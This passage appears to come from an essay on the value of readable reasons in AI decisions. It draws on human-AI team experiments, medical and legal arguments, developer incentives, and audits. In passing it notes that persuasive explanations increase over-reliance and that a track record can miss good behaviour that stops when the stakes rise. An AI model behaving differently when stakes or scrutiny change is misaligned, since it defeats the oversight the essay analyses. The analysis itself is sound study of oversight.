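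Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were favourable, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. People judging reviews earned 5 cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, a score they could not reach by copying the system.

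One group saw the system's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the answer and confidence level, and 88% when an explanation was added. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

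The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the system's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers call accepting the wrong answers over-reliance. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the system's mistakes there were obvious and people learned to trust it less.

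The LSAT experiment put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers took arguments for the correct answers from a textbook and wrote equally concise arguments in the same tone for the wrong ones, so participants saw a sensible-looking argument whether the system's answer was right or wrong. The experiment shows how people respond to persuasion, but it isn't a good test of whether a system's own working would have exposed its mistakes.

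Bansal and colleagues also presented the case for a second answer whenever the system was unsure of its first. People then agreed with the system less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer helped only if they could find a better one themselves. An office that can refer doubtful cases to a specialist might benefit more from the same doubts.

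*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

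It mattered much more whether the person or the system was better at the task. When the person was better, the team usually beat both, but when the system was better, the team usually did worse than the system alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
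| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. If so, a checker who is weak at the task is likely to overrule a strong system in the wrong cases, unless its reasons let them spot errors in problems they could not have solved themselves.

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Results varied enormously between experiments, and an average near zero could include some helpful explanations and some harmful ones. Vaccaro's team expects the effect to depend on other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this. The experiments also predate models that write long chains of reasoning.

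*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a newer experiment with a better result, in which people answered LSAT questions with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
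| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the model alone.

This model was as accurate as the readable system in the illustration, so its figures can be used in the same calculation. A checker who sees the explanations catches 47.5% of errors and wrongly refers 10.8% of correct answers, which leaves a loss of about 0.24 per case, compared with 0.32 for a checker who sees only the answers. The explanations would therefore be well worth adding to this model, but they would not justify choosing it over an unreadable model that was right 80% of the time.

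That conclusion could change, because the experiment counted only people who found the right answer. Someone who rejected the model's wrong answer and chose another wrong one would still have noticed a problem and could have referred the case. If people rejected more than about 57% of the model's wrong answers, the readable model would be the better choice.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when people read flawed reasoning, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Those who agreed also noticed fewer flaws, which suggests that readers check reasoning less carefully when they like the conclusion. The causation may partly run the other way, since someone who misses a flaw is more likely to agree. Missing steps were the hardest flaws to detect, so training a model to write shorter solutions may make its errors harder to catch.

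An explanation can also be clear without letting anyone check the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that this is why explanations rarely improve joint performance. Highlighted words in a beer review may show what influenced the system, but you still have to read the whole review to know whether the reviewer liked the beer. By contrast, the equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 is all anyone needs to check a factorization of 8,051.

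According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measures that force people to think before relying on advice have reduced over-reliance without making people better at knowing when to rely on it. People rejected more bad advice, but presumably more good advice too.

Links to sources can help, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies finding that few people examine the evidence behind an AI system's answers. Paid participants in a short experiment may therefore catch a larger share of errors than a clerk reading her two-hundredth file of the week would.

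### Proven accuracy without an explanation

Requiring readable reasons can reduce performance, and an organization could avoid that loss by relying on a system's proven accuracy instead. The philosopher London thinks that proven accuracy can justify using a medical tool even if nobody can explain how it works. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make medical predictions and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

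Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilizes mood. But convincing explanations have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations were as effective.

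On this view, regulators should treat a predictive tool much like a drug. They should approve it for particular tasks, compare it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it once doctors use it. If an opaque tool misses 5 cancers in 100 and a readable one misses 10, a hospital that insists on the readable one has to show that its doctors will find the 5 additional cancers it misses.

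Critics reply that accuracy measured in a trial may not hold at another hospital, which may have different patients, scanners or treatments. Even in the same hospital, a model that scores well on past patients can become dangerous once doctors act on its predictions, as the pneumonia models could have for people with asthma.

A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions would probably have exposed that danger, but only after patients sent home by mistake had died. Researchers who could read the rule found the problem without harming anyone. Monitoring after approval also finds errors only after patients have been harmed. It works quickly for pneumonia, where deaths usually happen within weeks, but a tool that predicts cancer ten years ahead could be wrong for years before anyone knew.

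Reading a model won't reliably reveal a change in conditions either. A doctor may see that a score depends on a blood test without knowing that the laboratory has changed its equipment. She may also mistake a correlation in the model for a cause and try to treat it. A readable model is most useful when the reader knows something relevant that the data do not contain, as the doctors did about the care asthma patients received.

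Patients benefit from an accurate prediction only if their doctors understand it and act on it. Some philosophers therefore argue that a less accurate tool could lead to better care if doctors could interpret it. This is possible, but it isn't a reason to prefer interpretable tools in general. A trial comparing an interpretable tool with a more accurate one would show which improved patients' health more.

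Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects another defence of opaque tools, that doctors' own decisions are just as opaque and yet patients accept the simplified reasons they give. A stated reason can restrain what a person does afterwards. If a doctor refuses someone an operation because he is over 80 and then recommends it to a patient of 85, her colleagues will want to know why. A program that produces a separate explanation for each prediction is under no such pressure to be consistent.

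### Reasons owed to the people affected

So far, reasons have been justified only by the errors they prevent. American law often treats them the same way. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is entitled to depends on something close to a break-even calculation. It considers how important the decision is to that person, how much an additional safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

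Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, objects that such a calculation overlooks what officials owe to the people they govern. He argues that someone who must obey an order without being told why becomes a mere object of official power, and that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". If he is right, an office that stops a woman's benefits owes her a reason, even if reading it would never uncover a mistake.

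Mashaw's view would extend the right to reasons well beyond people who can appeal. American law often gives no such right to people who would benefit if an agency enforced its rules against someone else, as the neighbours of a polluting factory would. He thinks they have a claim to know why the agency did nothing.

He accepts that courts can't enforce this right in every dispute and that some decisions affect too many people for officials to write to each one. The European Union's code of good administration lets officials send a standard statement about such decisions, as long as they give a fuller explanation to anyone who asks.

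Mashaw also cites Justice Marshall, who answered complaints about the burden by writing that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." That isn't always true, because a person can have good grounds for a judgment without being able to put them into words. Marshall's remark is more convincing when a rule already determines the decision, because the official only has to name the rule and the facts.

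The argument from respect also leaves open how much accuracy a government should give up. If an office replaces the unreadable system in the illustration with the readable one and nobody catches any errors, 200 more people in every thousand get the wrong decision. Some of them will lose money they need, and a letter of explanation doesn't seem to show them more respect than a correct payment would. The argument is strongest where the loss of accuracy is small, or where the state is punishing someone or taking something away. It hardly applies to a model that proves theorems or plays chess.

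Reasons can also help people compare their treatment with that of others. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason is typically broader than the decision it supports. If an office refuses a grant because the application was a day late, it should refuse other late applicants too. The rejected applicant can use this to challenge the decision, but only if lateness was the real reason.

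Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes of reasons in law. Reasons lead officials to make better and fairer decisions, help people challenge those decisions, respect the people on both sides as responsible agents, and strengthen the institution's authority. They argue that the explanations AI systems give to the public serve only the last purpose well. An official who has to explain a decision may make it more carefully to protect her reputation, which a program doesn't have. An explanation that makes a bad decision easier to accept could do more harm than no explanation.

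This criticism applies to explanations that a second program adds to a finished prediction. It applies less when developers train a system against a checker, because that training can change the system's answers as well as its explanations. It also does not rule out that an explanation can be useful in a particular case, such as one that tells a person which debt counted against them.

Officials can lose the same benefits if they let a machine write their reasons for them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses referees in Nevada who use generative AI to help decide benefits cases, and asks whether it is legal and moral to make justifications so easy to produce. If a referee decides in a minute and a program writes three pages of reasons, the file is no longer evidence that anybody thought about the case. The office would avoid most of the work of giving reasons, but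 it would also lose much of the benefit.

It is uncertain how much giving reasons improves human decisions in government. Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, writes that legal scholars have long doubted whether public reasons are effective, and calls the practice "surprisingly unexamined empirically". A finding that reasons had no effect on accuracy would undermine the argument that they improve decisions enough to offset the performance lost by requiring them, but not Mashaw's case for them.

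### The developer who pays alone

An AI developer may think readable reasoning benefits the public enough to justify some loss in performance, and still not want to accept that loss. Customers can easily see that a model solves fewer problems or answers more slowly, but they are less likely to notice the errors that somebody could catch by reading its reasoning. Suppose two developers compete, and the first earns the hypothetical profits in this table.

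| | Rival keeps reasoning readable | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| First developer keeps reasoning readable | 3 | 1 |
| First developer does not | 4 | 2 |

The first developer earns more by giving up readability, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both give it up and earn 2 when they could each have earned 3. A developer that alone keeps its model readable may also do little good. If four-fifths of its customers switch to the rival, only the remaining fifth benefit from the more readable model. This is an argument for a rule that all developers have to follow.

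The argument depends on customers preferring the less readable model. A customer who bears the losses from errors has reason to prefer the more readable one if its checkers are good enough. In the illustration, a checker who catches 80% of errors reduces the loss to 0.115 per case, compared with 0.20 for the unchecked system, so that customer should be willing to pay more for the readable model. A bank that wrongly refuses loans has less reason to pay more, because much of the harm falls on the applicants.

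Developers have accepted small losses in performance despite competition. DeepSeek, for example, let its model get slightly worse at coding to keep the model's reasoning in one language. A loss of 20 percentage points in accuracy would be much harder to accept. A developer could limit the loss by offering the model with readable reasoning only for work in which errors have serious consequences, and a faster or more accurate model for everything else.

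Developers can also use competition as an excuse. A company that says competition rules out readable reasoning should be able to say how much accuracy it would lose or how much more computation it would need, and why it expects customers to leave as a result. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company has a real competitive problem or is reluctant to accept any sacrifice.

### Substitutes for reasons

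Organizations have other ways to supervise a decision-maker whose reasons they can't read. Each focuses on something different, so each can miss different problems.

| Substitute | What people examine | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | How often past decisions were right | New conditions, rare disasters, and good behaviour that stops when the stakes rise |
| Outcome accountability | Results that the decision-maker has to answer for | Luck, delayed harm, and harm that nobody records |
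| Spot audits | A random sample of decisions | Isolated errors outside the sample, and errors the auditor would also make |
| Explanations written afterwards | An account of a finished decision | The real basis of the decision |

A track record is most informative when the work is repetitive and the right answer soon becomes known. Even a long record provides little information about rare events. If a system has made 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% upper confidence limit. If each disaster caused a loss of 1,000 units, that rate would mean an average loss of 3 units per decision, far more than the loss from all the ordinary errors in the illustration.

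Records can also be incomplete in a way that favours the decision-maker. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. It could reject thousands of reliable applicants and still have an excellent record on the loans it made.

Outcome accountability has the same gap, and it also tempts people to avoid difficult cases. A surgeon whose hospital judges her by her patients' deaths can improve her figures by refusing to operate on the sickest. Outcome accountability also depends on results arriving soon after the decision. The tournament forecasters learned their results within months, but a judge who decides which parent a child will live with never finds out how the child would have fared with the other.

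Spot audits are better at finding habits than isolated mistakes. If auditors examine a random 5% of decisions, they have a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. If the decision-maker repeats an error 20 times, the chance that at least one instance is in the sample rises to 64%, and for 50 times it is 92%:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of times the error occurs

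This assumes that an auditor who sees the error will recognize it. In Gujarat, the regulator could check auditors' pollution readings by measuring again, without asking anyone to explain them. A decision about which child is at risk is harder to audit, because the auditor may have no better information than the official had. An audit also works only if the decision-maker can't predict which cases the auditors will examine.

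Explanations written after a decision don't affect it, but critics such as Rudin object that they only approximate what an opaque system did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

The experiments give mixed support to the claim about accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' system used a method of this kind to highlight phrases in the reviews, but the highlights did not improve accuracy more than showing the system's confidence did. The claim about justification has a different weakness. A clinician can use an approximate explanation to defend a decision that the system made for other reasons, and she and the patient may not realize it.

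Of these four substitutes, only an explanation tells someone about his own case. A man who has been refused a loan can't do much with the fact that the bank is right nine times in ten. If the bank says it counted a debt he has already repaid, he can send the receipt. But if the bank's system actually turned him down because of his postcode, the receipt won't get him the loan.
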